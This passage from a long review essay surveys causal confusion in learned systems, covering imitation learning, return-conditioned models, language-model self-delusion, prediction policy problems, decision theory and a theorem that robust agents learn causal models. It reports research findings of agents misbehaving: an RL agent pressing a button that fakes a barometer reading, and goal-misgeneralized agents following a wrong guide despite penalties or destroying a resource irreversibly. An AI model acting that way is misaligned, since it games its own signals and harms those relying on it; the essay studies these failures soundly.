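| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
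| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied a lot between runs, but the policy that predicted less well did better on every driving measure. The history contains useful information about the road as well as clues to the previous action, so nobody can assume that it should be left out.

To remedy this, de Haan and colleagues propose experiments to find out which inputs matter. They train a single network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it contains a policy for every subset. With 30 inputs, that is about a billion policies. To choose among them, they either let some policies act and compare the total rewards, or ask the expert what to do in situations where the policies disagree. They don't need to test every subset, because they fit a simple model that gives each input its own weight.

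Acting and comparing rewards found the right inputs in MountainCar and Hopper within tens of episodes. A rival method that also learns by acting needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. Asking the expert also helped on these two tasks and took far fewer queries than DAgger, which needed hundreds for MountainCar and tens of thousands for Hopper. In the Atari games, the expert's answers were ineffective, but comparing rewards let the imitators in Pong and UpNDown play as well as those without the misleading number.

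The method works best if each input represents a separate feature of the scene. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled the inputs together in MountainCar, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trials and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. They had also added the misleading input themselves. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) criticizes these simplified settings and addresses the more specific and common case in which an imitator copies its previous action. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) propose a method that needs neither expert queries nor rewards but requires the ability to set the system's starting state. They tested it on two simple control tasks.

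### Mistaking luck for skill

A developer who does not want to imitate average behaviour can instead train a model on records labelled with how well each episode turned out, then have it predict the actions that go with a high score. The Decision Transformer, a sequence model, works this way. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that this fails when chance affects the outcome.

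In their example, a safe action always pays 1. One of two gambles pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. The records contain each of the three actions equally often. Among the episodes that ended with exactly 1, two-thirds used the safe action and one-third used this gamble. A model asked for a score of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average payoff is

(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5) ≈ −0.17.

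More data would only make the model reproduce these proportions more exactly. The developer kept only the successful episodes, which removed the ones in which the same gamble lost. The request for a high score acts as false evidence about how the gamble will turn out, much as the choice of a box did about the prize.

Paster and colleagues prove when such a request can be reliably met, assuming unlimited data and a perfect model. Knowing that the goal was reached must not change the probabilities of what the world does after given actions. In a world without chance this always holds, because repeating the actions repeats the result. Their remedy, ESPER, sorts the recorded episodes into groups in such a way that the grouping reveals nothing about luck, and labels every episode with the average score of its group. The model can then be asked for a high average. On three tasks where the best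 possible average is 1, the results were:

| | Asking for a high score | ESPER |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Asking a system for success can also make it choose overly cautious actions. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first pick wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. If players choose at random, two-thirds of the winners start with a heart, because most players who start with a diamond pick a heart later. A model trained on records of these games and asked for winning moves therefore usually starts with a heart. It chooses its first move as if it would go on to play like the random players, although it would actually pick the remaining two diamonds.

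### Whether larger models grow out of it

Most of these experiments used small networks, and larger ones may behave differently. There is reason to expect size to help with these errors when the data include the cause, but not when the cause is missing. In the driving example, the pedestrian is visible in the image. A model that correctly predicts the start of each braking episode has a lower error than one that predicts braking only after the brake light comes on, so a better fit to the data can lead the model to the right cause. In the box example, the data don't include the cause, so even a model that fits them perfectly is still deluded. Douglas and colleagues make this point about both self-delusion and the card game.

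Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, report that larger imitators are less causally confused. They trained models of 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on recordings of people playing more than forty video games. The full collection has over 8,300 hours, of which the scaling study used about 7,000. The models receive the screen images and the player's past actions, so they can learn to repeat the player's last action.

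Yue and colleagues began with a toy version of the braking problem, in which small networks took as input whether there was an obstacle, whether the brake light was on, and some random noise. They scored each network by how much more likely it was, on a logarithmic scale, to brake for an obstacle without the light than for the light without an obstacle. Networks with more layers learned the correct rule faster. A linear network made no progress, even though a linear rule could have solved the problem.

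Nobody knows the right answer for every frame of a real game, so for the large models they used a different score. They replaced some of the images with ones from other scenes of the same game, left the past actions unchanged, and measured how much the model's predicted actions changed. A high score means that the model relies more on the images. The score generally rose with model size and the amount of data, except with the smallest dataset, which had 30 million frames.

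This is evidence against Kirk and Krueger's 2022 worry that imitators would stay just as confused as they grew. But the score measures only whether a model uses the images at all, so a model that relied on the wrong part of them, for example by braking whenever it saw a brake light on the screen, could score well. Yue and colleagues also found that the score kept rising after a model had begun to overfit (get worse on new data). Performance in play followed size less closely. On a simple racing course the four models, from smallest to largest, took 42, 37, 44 and 37 seconds per lap. In a shooting game the largest was clearly best, with a score of 37 against 21 to 28 for the others. The models' depth did not increase steadily with size (they had 10, 20, 9 and 22 layers), so the large-scale results cannot confirm that depth is what helps.

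Yue and colleagues conclude in the paper that scaling may be one approach to the problem, but on their project page they call scale a "practical, robust solution". The evidence supports the paper's more cautious claim. Their training recipe also includes corrections, which they recorded by letting a model play and having a person take over when it got stuck. These corrections make up less than 1% of the data, but they show what a person does in situations the model created.

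*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested language models for something similar to self-delusion. Sinha and colleagues gave each model a list that assigned a number to each word, then gave it one word per turn and asked it to keep a running total of the numbers. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model in the initial test had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Sinha and colleagues then edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. They scored each new step relative to the previous total, so an old mistake did not automatically make a new answer wrong. The models were less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more errors, and larger models were no less susceptible.

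A model trained to predict text can be expected to behave this way, since a transcript full of wrong sums will probably continue with another one. As in the card game, the model treats the earlier moves as evidence of its own competence. Sinha and colleagues suggest prediction training as the cause but did not isolate its effect. Their task also involves no expert with hidden knowledge, so it does not test the mechanism that Ortega and colleagues describe. The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a counter that only had to go up by one stayed accurate where the running total had failed.

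Sinha and colleagues found that models that write out their reasoning before answering were not affected by their earlier mistakes. This could be because developers usually train such models with reinforcement learning, or because the models work out each step afresh. The comparison doesn't separate these two explanations.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning trains a system on the rewards that follow actions. On-policy learning uses the system's own current actions, which removes the cause of the self-delusion. When the model from the slot machine example plays for itself, its choices depend only on what it has observed. The records of its games therefore show it playing machine 1 equally often after a given history, whether machine 1 is better or worse. A model that fits these records learns not to treat its choice as evidence of which machine is better, and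 so arrives at the intervention formula without being given any causal information.

Douglas and colleagues prove that if a model is repeatedly retrained on its own actions and their outcomes, its self-delusions disappear and its policy approaches the best one. In the card game, the chance that the model starts with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5, because its later moves no longer spoil a good start. They confirm the effect with small models in simple games, and suggest that it is one reason why fine-tuning with human feedback makes language models more capable.

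Retraining does not give the model the expert's knowledge. However much it practices with the two boxes, it will still find the prize only half the time, though it will now predict this correctly. To do better, it would need some way to find out where the prize is before choosing.

The outcomes a model learns from also have to come from the world. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's output is added to its training text, learning from that text will only confirm its delusions. In the Maxwell example, retraining would help if someone checked the author's name and based the reward on whether it was correct. If the people or programs that assign rewards don't check, a confident wrong answer can get as high a reward as a right one.

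Reinforcement learning from somebody else's records (off-policy learning) brings the original problem back, because the person who chose the recorded actions may have known things that the system cannot see. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested this in twelve Atari games by hiding parts of the screen from the learner while it learned from a demonstrator's play. A method that allowed for hidden causes did better than its standard counterparts in all twelve. A developer who says that reinforcement learning has fixed a system's causal errors therefore needs to say whose actions the system learned from, and whether it practised in the situations where people will use it.

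## When correlations are enough for good decisions

The failures described so far came from correlations that did not reflect the effects of the system's own actions. But many decisions based on correlations turn out well. Someone who takes an umbrella because the sky is dark may know only that dark skies and rain tend to go together, but they still stay dry. Whether a correlation is enough depends on the decision, where the data came from, and sometimes what other people know.

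### Umbrellas and rain dances

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares deciding whether to take an umbrella with deciding whether to pay for a rain dance. A policymaker in a drought should pay for a rain dance only if it causes rain. Taking an umbrella makes sense if rain is likely enough, whatever the cause.

To state this generally, let X₀ be the action, Y the outcome (rain) and π(X₀, Y) the payoff. A change in the action changes the payoff by

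dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀).

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is what the action is worth at a given level of rain. An umbrella is worth more when it rains, so this term requires a prediction of Y. The product that follows is the causal part, because ∂Y/∂X₀ is how much the action changes the rain. This derivative is zero for umbrellas, which leaves a pure prediction problem. Rain dances have no value apart from the rain they might bring, so for them only the causal part remains. In a pure prediction problem, the predictors don't have to cause the rain, so a barometer is good enough.

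Kleinberg and colleagues apply this to hip and knee replacements in Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. The surgery is painful and recovery takes months, so it is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. The researchers trained a model on 65,395 patients, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, to predict who would die between one and twelve months after surgery. Overall, 4.2% of patients died in that period. Among the 1% with the highest predicted risk, about half did (the paper gives 56% in its text and 43.5% in a table). In a simulation, giving the operations of the riskiest 10% to other eligible patients averted 10,512 futile operations a year and freed $158 million. It also postponed surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have survived.

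The researchers used causal knowledge that was not in the model. They left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused them. They assumed that the surgery helps patients who live long enough. They also considered whether the riskiest patients might have the most to gain, and found that signs of need, such as visits to a doctor for joint pain, did not vary significantly with predicted risk. Even the umbrella example relies on the causal fact that umbrellas keep people dry, but Kleinberg and colleagues put this fact in the payoff function, which they assume is known. If Y stood for getting wet instead of for rain, the umbrella would affect Y, and the problem would no longer be one of pure prediction.

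The approach fails if the action affects the predicted quantity. Like the joint replacement policy, the cancer centre that withheld radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours used a forecast of death to decide who should go without a treatment. But radiotherapy prolonged those patients' lives, while a new hip is unlikely to have much effect on survival after the first month. An action may also have no effect on the outcome at a small scale but change it at a large one, as the windmills did.

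Sometimes the action taken prevents us from observing the outcome we want to predict. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied judges who decide whether to detain defendants before trial. A judge needs to know what a defendant would do if released, but the records show this only for defendants who were released. The paper reports large potential gains from better predictions, but says that realising them requires unbiased estimates of what would have happened under other decisions. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and described every one as a "free lunch". They took this as a reason for more development and careful evaluation, but not necessarily for wider use.

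### Right choices from wrong numbers

A system can also choose well when its action affects the outcome but it misjudges by how much. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, point out that a decision to treat someone depends only on whether the effect is above some threshold. An estimate on the right side of the threshold leads to the right decision, however inaccurate it is. They therefore judge a decision rule by its expected regret (the average gap between the outcomes of the best action and the chosen one) rather than by the error in its effect estimates.

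Suppose a shop should send a voucher to customers if it raises their chance of buying by more than 1 percentage point, and for a certain group the true effect is 2 points. The shop could estimate the effect from a small randomised experiment, which has no bias but a lot of random error. It could also use its much larger sales records, which have little random error but some bias from confounding. If the random errors follow a normal distribution, the chances of a wrong decision are as follows:

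| Source of the estimate | Average estimate | Standard error | Chance of not sending the voucher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | 2.0 | 2.0 | 31% |
| Records, bias −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2% |
| Records, bias +1.5 | 3.5 | 0.25 | under 0.1% |
| Records, bias −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 98% |

With more records, the shop would eventually always be right if the bias were −0.5 and always wrong if it were −1.5. An upward bias helps with these customers, but a bias of +1.5 would also make the shop send vouchers to 98% of the groups on whom the vouchers have no effect. Overestimates help most when they are concentrated among people with large effects. Fernández-Loría and Provost suggest that this can happen in advertising, where confounding may be strongest for likely buyers, whom ads may also influence most.

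In the hospital example, confounding took 24 points off a true benefit of 20, which made the treatment look harmful. If it had taken off 15, the system would have badly underestimated the benefit but still given everyone the treatment. The records alone can't show how large the bias is, so a developer who relies on correlations needs some other reason to think that the bias is small or in a harmless direction.

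Companies often show ads to the people most likely to buy without estimating the ads' effects, even though some of those people would have bought anyway. Fernández-Loría and Provost tested this approach on data from the advertising company Criteo, which had shown or withheld ads at random for nearly 14 million users. They trained one decision tree to estimate the effect of the ad and another to predict who would buy without seeing it. They trained the second tree only on the 15% of users who had not seen the ad, so it had far less data than the first and none about how people respond to ads. It was still better at finding the users whom the ad influenced most. In these data, the same features predicted purchases and effects, and purchases were easier to predict. However, the study compared only two simple models on one dataset.

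Fernández-Loría and Loría (2025) explain in *The Amenability Framework* when ranking people by their chance of buying a product can substitute for ranking them by the effect of an ad. Suppose people buy when their interest in the product exceeds some level, and the ad raises everyone's interest by the same small amount. The ad then changes the decisions only of people who were just below that level. If few people are close to buying, those with the highest chance of buying are also the most likely to be just below the level, so the two rankings are the same.

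The match does not have to be perfect. Let ρ be the correlation between what the substitute measures and the true effect. In a simplified model, Fernández-Loría and Loría give both estimates random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The true effects vary between people with a standard deviation of 1/λ, and the quantity behind the substitute with one of λ. The correlations with the true effect are then

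direct estimate: 1/√(1 + λ²)

substitute: λρ/√(1 + λ²),

so the substitute is better when λρ > 1. If λ is 2, a correlation ρ above 0.5 is enough. The direct estimate then has a correlation of 0.45 with the truth, and a substitute with ρ = 0.8 has one of 0.72.

This approach fails when the action helps some people and harms others. A message that encourages people to vote may work or backfire depending on which party they support, and their usual likelihood of voting does not indicate which will happen. Fernández-Loría and Provost report that outcome predictions have done poorly in some attempts to stop customers from leaving, where negative effects matter. A ranking also shows only whom to treat first, so if the treatment harms everyone, treating the people at the top of a correct ranking still does harm. *Causal Post-Processing of Predictive Models* (2024) says that precise effect estimates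 are unnecessary as long as the ranking is good and the people with high scores benefit overall. Showing that they benefit requires evidence beyond the ranking.

### Learning from one's own trials

A system can learn which action works better by trying the actions itself, even if it has no model of why that action works better. It may not be able to learn this from records of doctors' choices when the records leave out the doctors' reasons.

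*Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2021) uses a small simulation to test whether standard algorithms manage this. A dog wants to go for a walk and has to decide whether to wear a coat. High air pressure makes sunshine likely in the next period, and low pressure makes rain likely. The dog can see a barometer, which is right 90% of the time. It can also press a button that sets the barometer to high without affecting the weather. In each period the dog can wait, press the button, or leave with or without its coat. Its reward is 8 for going without a coat in the sun, 4 for wearing one in the rain, −8 for the wrong clothes, and −1 for waiting or pressing the button.

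Ashton compared two algorithms. DQN is an off-policy method that stores its experiences and keeps learning from them after its policy has changed. A2C is an on-policy method that learns only from its current policy. Ashton trained each of them ten times per condition, with the pressure visible or hidden, and gave DQN five times as many episodes because it learns less efficiently. In the first experiment, the pressure in each period was independent of the one before. In the other, it stayed the same with a probability of 75%. The average rewards were:

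| | DQN (off-policy) | A2C (on-policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pressure, visible | 5.39 | 4.80 |
| Independent pressure, hidden | 2.05 | 4.15 |
| Persistent pressure, visible | 4.60 | 4.58 |
| Persistent pressure, hidden | 0.87 | 3.58 |

When the pressure was hidden and independent, the best policy was to wait for a high reading and then leave without a coat. A2C learned this policy in all ten runs, while DQN learned to press the button when the reading was low in all ten of its runs. With persistent pressure, A2C again always found the best policy. DQN still pressed the button, though in two runs its policy also depended somewhat on the weather outside.

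The payoffs show how the mistake can arise. After a genuine high reading, the chance of sun is 82%, so leaving without a coat is worth 5.12 on average. If the pressure is independent and the dog has pressed the button, the chance of sun is only 50% and leaving without a coat is worth 0. The dog sees the same high reading in both cases, so an algorithm that learns a single value for that reading will average over them. Suppose four-fifths of the high readings in its memory are genuine. A high reading then seems to be worth about 4.1, and pressing the button about 2.9 after the penalty for pressing and a small discount for the delay. Going out with a coat at a low reading is worth 1.84, so pressing looks better, even though it loses 1 on average.

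Ashton suggests that DQN fails because it mixes experiences in this way, but does not test this explanation. The two algorithms also differ in other ways, so the experiment cannot show that on-policy methods in general avoid this error. Ashton concedes that including past actions in what the dog sees might solve the problem. Both algorithms learned from their own actions, so running its own trials is not always enough for a learner. It also has to keep the readings it caused separate from those it only observed.

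### What trials miss

Even a perfect randomised trial can miss something important. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, imagine a casino with two models of slot machine. Gamblers are drawn to one or the other depending on whether they are drunk and whether the machine is blinking, but they don't know this about themselves. The casino does, and has set the machines to pay out less often to people who follow their inclination:

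| | Follows inclination | Plays the other machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sober gambler | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk gambler | 20% | 40% |

Half of the gamblers are drunk, so gamblers who choose their own machine win 15% of the time, although the law requires a rate of at least 30%. Inspectors assign gamblers to machines at random and find that both machines pay out exactly 30% of the time, so the casino passes. Standard bandit algorithms, which learn by trying out options and favouring those that pay, did no better than choosing at random. They estimated the average effect of each machine correctly, but the averages are equal and so gave no reason to prefer either machine.

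A gambler who always played the other machine would win 45% of the time. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore propose choosing the action that pays best given what one was inclined to do. To learn which action that is, the gambler stops before playing, notes which machine they were about to choose, and then picks one at random. The inclination is useful because it carries information about hidden facts that also affect the payout. A learned system's inclination adds no information if it depends only on inputs the system already takes into account. But the system may be working with people whose inclinations do add information. The hospital's system, for example, could record what the doctor intended to do before making a recommendation.

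A system also learns little from trials about rare harms. If an action causes a disaster once in 10,000 uses, a system that tries it 1,000 times has a 90% chance of never seeing one. If a harm is common but irreversible, the system learns about it only after it can't be undone. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent to chop down trees in a grid world where trees grow back more slowly when fewer are left. At first the agent was so clumsy that getting better at chopping always increased its reward. It then became good enough to cut down nearly every tree, and got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where no trees grew back once they were all gone, the agent still cut them all down and could not recover.

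Another problem arises when two things always occur together in training. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which changed each episode. It received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner and to remember the route after the partner had gone. The researchers then gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following this partner even though it could see the penalties it was receiving, and it scored much lower than it would have by moving at random.

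The agent had learned from its own actions, so hidden confounding of those actions was not the problem. But in training, following its partner and visiting the spheres in the right order always led to the same reward. An agent can't distinguish two features of its surroundings by varying its own actions if those features always occur together. Shah and colleagues say the agent had learned the wrong goal, which was to follow its partner. One could also say that it had the right goal and a fixed belief that partners are reliable, and its behaviour fits either description.

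They found something similar in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten example dialogues in which it had to ask the user for exactly two unknown numbers before working out a sum. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was.

More varied training can help if it separates the features in question. In another of Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent collected apples, and shields to protect itself from monsters. When its training episodes lasted only 25 steps, monsters were nearly always around, and it later kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone. With episodes of 100 steps, it learned to switch to apples. They note that it is difficult to anticipate every kind of variety that will matter. Some features of the world, such as the absence of a pandemic, may stay fixed throughout training.

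### Taking one's reasons into account

Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent needs causal beliefs to make decisions. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by the outcomes an agent should expect after learning that it has performed the act, so it uses P(outcome | act). Causal decision theory uses P(outcome | do(act)). The hospital's system followed a crude version of the evidential rule. Defenders of evidential decision theory reply that it gives bad advice only to agents who ignore some of their evidence.

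Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, illustrates this reply with a standard example. Suppose smoking were harmless, but a gene made people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. As with Cheryl and her bananas, an agent that went by the observed frequencies would give up smoking for no benefit, and one that knew whether it had the gene would not. Agents rarely know their genes, but the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that they don't need to, because the gene makes people smoke by giving them an urge, which they can notice. Once they have taken the urge into account, smoking is no further evidence about the gene.

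In general, if Z includes everything that directly influences the choice of an act A, then

P(Y | A, Z) = P(Y | do(A), Z).

With Z held fixed, the only remaining connection between the act and the outcome is the act's own effect. This is an instance of the back-door criterion, and Bareinboim and colleagues use the same idea when they have gamblers note their inclinations. The idea is promising for learned systems because a developer can record every input a system uses to choose. A system that learns from such records can be correct about the effects of its actions without distinguishing between observing and intervening.

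If the records describe other people's choices, however, Z has to include those people's reasons, which the hospital's records left out. The choice must also still vary once Z is known, and it doesn't if a system's inputs completely determine what it does. Adding some randomness to the system's choices solves this, but the system will then sometimes take the worse action.

Vassend, writing in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, argues that evidential reasoning cannot reproduce all causal reasoning even when it accounts for confounders. The argument concerns cases where it is best to leave something alone. For example, a building's heating might switch itself on in cold weather and off in mild weather, and get this right 95% of the time. Cold and mild weather are equally common, and the building is comfortable whenever the heating suits the weather. An operator who cannot see the weather can force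 the heating on or off, but either choice makes the building comfortable only half the time, so the operator should leave it alone.

Vassend claims that anyone can see this without knowing the exact probabilities, because two things are obvious. Leaving the system alone does not change how likely it is to work well, and interfering makes that less likely. Evidential decision theory cannot accept both. Vassend sets up the problem without assigning probabilities to the acts, but the conflict is easiest to see with them. If the operator thinks there is a 40% chance that they will interfere, the overall probability of comfort is

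0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

Learning that they will leave the heating alone raises this probability from 77% to 95%, so in evidential terms doing nothing improves the odds. Causal decision theory instead compares each act with how the system behaves undisturbed, and by that comparison leaving the heating alone has no effect on the probability.

This doesn't show that an evidential agent would make the wrong choice. If it knows that the probability of comfort is 95% when it leaves the heating alone and 50% when it interferes, it will leave the heating alone. The objection is that without such numbers, it cannot reason its way to that choice as people do. One could reply that decision theory need not explain where an agent's probabilities come from. Vassend answers that if each side may justify its probabilities in any way it likes, the theories no longer differ.

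In practice, a learned system's conclusions depend on where its numbers come from. In records of the heating running without interference, the building is comfortable 95% of the time whether the heating is on or off. A system that used these figures would conclude that forcing the heating on does no harm. To learn that forcing it on reduces the figure to 50%, the system needs records of somebody interfering, or a causal model that shows what interference would disrupt.

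Causal decision theory has its critics too. *Causal Decision Theory is false* constructs a case in which the theory recommends a bet the agent is certain to lose over one she is certain to win. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment accepts that such cases support evidential decision theory and that others support the causal theory, and proposes a new account to handle both. These disputes mostly concern unusual cases. In ordinary ones, such as the smoking gene, both sides want the same answer but disagree about how the agent should reach it.

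### Causal knowledge that people supply

A developer could have prevented the mistake in Ashton's simulation by removing the button. None of the remaining actions affects the weather or the barometer, so the dog would have faced an umbrella problem, and the correlation between the barometer and the weather would have been enough for it to decide well. The system would understand no more than before, but the developer would have used their own causal knowledge to remove the one action that broke the correlation.

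The researchers in the joint replacement study did this when they decided what to predict and what the prediction would be used for. A company that ranks customers by their chance of buying does the same if it uses only ads that it knows rarely put people off. In each case somebody has to know, for every action the system can take, that the correlation it relies on will still hold after that action. This is easier than knowing the size of every effect, but an error can go unnoticed, as it did at the cancer centre.

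Choosing a method can commit its user to some of these assumptions, whether or not they realise it. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) notes that most reinforcement learning methods for making decisions rely on causal assumptions that their users do not always state. One is that there are no unmeasured confounders. Another, in its usual form, is that treating one person does not affect the outcome for anyone else, which is false for vaccines, for example.

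Restricting a system's actions works best when it has few of them. A system that can write and run programs has too many possible actions for anyone to examine in advance, so people may approve or reject each plan as the system proposes it. The approver then has to predict what the plan would do, and needs sources of knowledge other than the system's. A hospital manager who had seen only the totals for treated and untreated patients would have approved the plan to withhold treatment from everyone. Reviewers will also miss more harmful plans as the number of plans grows. If one plan in a hundred contains a harmful causal mistake and reviewers catch 90% of those plans, one harmful plan still gets through for every 1,000 proposed.

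Shah and colleagues discuss a way to use people's attention better. Much like Armstrong's AI in the maze, a system could keep all the rules that fit its training data and ask a person whenever those rules recommend different actions. The rules "follow the partner" and "visit the spheres in the rewarded order" recommend the same path with a good guide but different paths with the bad guide, so the system would ask before following the bad guide further. Shah and colleagues warn that a system that acts only when all its rules recommend the same action may be too cautious to be useful, while one that weighs the rules by probability depends heavily on the weights it starts with. The person also has to know the answer, which is less likely when the question is about an action's effects than when it is about what the designers wanted.

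When people can't predict a policy's effects, they can sometimes measure them. Fernández-Loría and Provost stress that estimating causal effects is still important for evaluating decisions, even where it isn't needed for making them. Like van Amsterdam and colleagues, they recommend randomised experiments on whole policies, including those based on non-causal models. Such an experiment usually needs far less data than training a model to estimate effects on individuals, because it only has to show whether people do better under one policy than another. The result applies to the policy, population and period studied, so anyone who relies on it later assumes that nothing relevant has changed.

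## What good performance under change implies about causal knowledge

A barometer is a good enough guide to whether to take an umbrella, as long as nobody interferes with it. If somebody might, its user needs to know more about what causes its reading. Several theorems assume that a system performs well across a wide range of changes or goals, and derive what it must know about causes.

The good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), a forerunner of these results, shows only that there is a best regulator that responds to each state of the system in one fixed way. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that this is much weaker than the usual reading, which is that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. A device that does the same thing in every state also responds to each state in one fixed way, but it models nothing.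 The newer theorems rule out such devices by requiring good performance in many different conditions, where a single fixed response would fail.

### A decision task that can shift

Richens and Everitt describe an environment as a set of variables with a causal graph. An agent observes some of the variables, chooses an action, and gets a utility that depends on the action and some of the variables. In the umbrella case, the variables are air pressure, the needle and rain. Pressure is low on half of all days. It rains on 80% of low-pressure days and 20% of the others, and the needle matches the pressure 90% of the time. The agent sees the needle. Compared with leaving the umbrella at home, taking it is worth 2 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, so the agent should take it when the chance of rain is above one third.

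A shift is an intervention on these variables. It can fix a variable at some value, or change the value by a rule such as swapping high and low, as long as the rule does not depend on other variables. Richens and Everitt call these local interventions. They also allow mixtures, in which one intervention happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q, and shifts that hide some of the agent's inputs.

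The theorem treats the agent as a map from shifts to policies. The agent receives a description of what has changed and returns a rule for choosing its action. For example, if a good umbrella agent learns that a child has set the needle by hand, it stops consulting the needle. The agent satisfies a regret bound δ if its expected utility is within δ of the best possible under every mixture of local interventions on all the environment's variables.

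Telling the agent about the shift makes its task easier, so an agent that had to discover the shift itself would need at least the same knowledge. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. The doctor cannot learn by trying random decisions, so they must rely on what they already know about the treatment's effects. If a developer instead retrains a system after every shift, the theorem applies to the system together with the new data, and the system need not have had the causal knowledge beforehand.

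The most important assumption is that the action does not affect any variable that affects the utility. Kleinberg and colleagues call tasks that meet this condition, such as the umbrella decision, pure prediction problems. The theorem shows that even in these tasks, an agent that has to cope with every shift needs more than correlations. But the assumption excludes most control tasks and most of reinforcement learning, where actions change the state of the world.

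Another assumption is that the best action depends on how the environment's variables are distributed. If one action were always best, the agent could take it without knowing anything about the environment. Each variable must also have a finite number of possible values, and the set of variables must include all their common causes, though the agent need not observe those causes. Whoever analyses the agent must know its utility function.

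The result holds for "almost all" environments, so the exceptions require exact coincidences. In Richens and Everitt's example, one variable changes how widely another varies but not its average, and only the average affects the expected utility. No choice the agent makes could then depend on the first variable.

### Reading a probability off a switch

Richens and Everitt prove that, under these assumptions, an optimal agent's policies for all the shifts determine the causal graph and all its probabilities. The graph includes every variable that affects the utility, directly or indirectly. The needle is one of them, since it affects what the agent does.

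The proof looks for the point at which the agent switches from one action to another. Suppose an experimenter wants to find p, the chance of rain when somebody sets the pressure to low, and can only watch the agent's choices. The experimenter covers the barometer. They tell the agent that with probability q somebody has set the pressure to low, and that otherwise somebody has forced the weather to stay dry. The expected value of taking the umbrella is then

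q × (2p − (1 − p)) − (1 − q) = 3pq − 1.

When q is 0, the weather is certain to be dry and the agent leaves the umbrella at home. As q rises, an optimal agent switches to taking it at q = 1/(3p). If it switches at about 0.42, p must be 0.8. If p is below one third, the agent never takes the umbrella in this test, so the experimenter has to mix in forced rain instead of forced dry weather.

| Intervention | Chance of rain | Mixed with | Agent switches at q = |
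|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure set to low | 80% | forced dry weather | 0.42 |
| Pressure set to high | 20% | forced rain | 0.83 |
| Needle set to low | 50% | forced dry weather | 0.67 |
| Needle set to high | 50% | forced dry weather | 0.67 |

The agent's choices imply that setting the needle doesn't affect the rain, so no causal path leads from one to the other. Setting the pressure does affect the rain, so there is a causal path from pressure to rain. The full proof examines each variable while interventions hold all the others fixed, which separates direct causes from indirect ones.

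A similar test reveals how the needle responds to pressure. This time the agent can see the barometer. The experimenter says that with probability q somebody has set the pressure to low and made it rain, and otherwise somebody has set the needle to low and kept the weather dry. The agent sees a low needle, which has a probability of 1 in the dry case and 0.9 in the rainy one, so an optimal agent switches at q = 1/(1 + 2 × 0.9), or about 0.36. With a barometer that read low only half the time when pressure was low, the agent would switch at 0.5. To choose well with either barometer, the agent has to know how reliable it is.

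The agent here makes a single yes-or-no choice to serve a single utility, yet its choices are enough to work out how variables that it may never observe, such as the pressure, affect one another. This may be less obvious than the claim that predicting the effects of interventions takes causal knowledge, because the agent never predicts anything.

### Agents that make small mistakes

An agent with some regret can switch a little too early or too late. With δ = 0.1 in the umbrella example, an agent facing a true rain probability of 80% may switch anywhere between q = 0.375 and q = 0.458, and the experimenter's estimate will be between 73% and 89%. Richens and Everitt prove more generally that, for small regret, the possible error in each recovered probability grows in proportion to δ and disappears when δ is zero.

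This error can hide weak causes. The same regret allows estimates between 45% and 56% when the true probability is 50%, so the experimenter would miss a cause that only raised the chance of rain from 50% to 52%. The recovery procedure adds an arrow only if the possible ranges for two estimates do not overlap, so it can miss weak arrows but does not add false ones.

The theorem still holds for optimal agents in environments that are close to one of the exact coincidences. These environments also become a problem when an agent makes mistakes, because its choices then give little evidence of a variable that barely affects which action is best.

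Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables. Even when regret was relatively high, the procedure recovered the causal structure much more accurately than random guessing. The simulations were small and matched the theorem's assumptions, so they show how the error grows with regret but not whether trained systems satisfy those assumptions.

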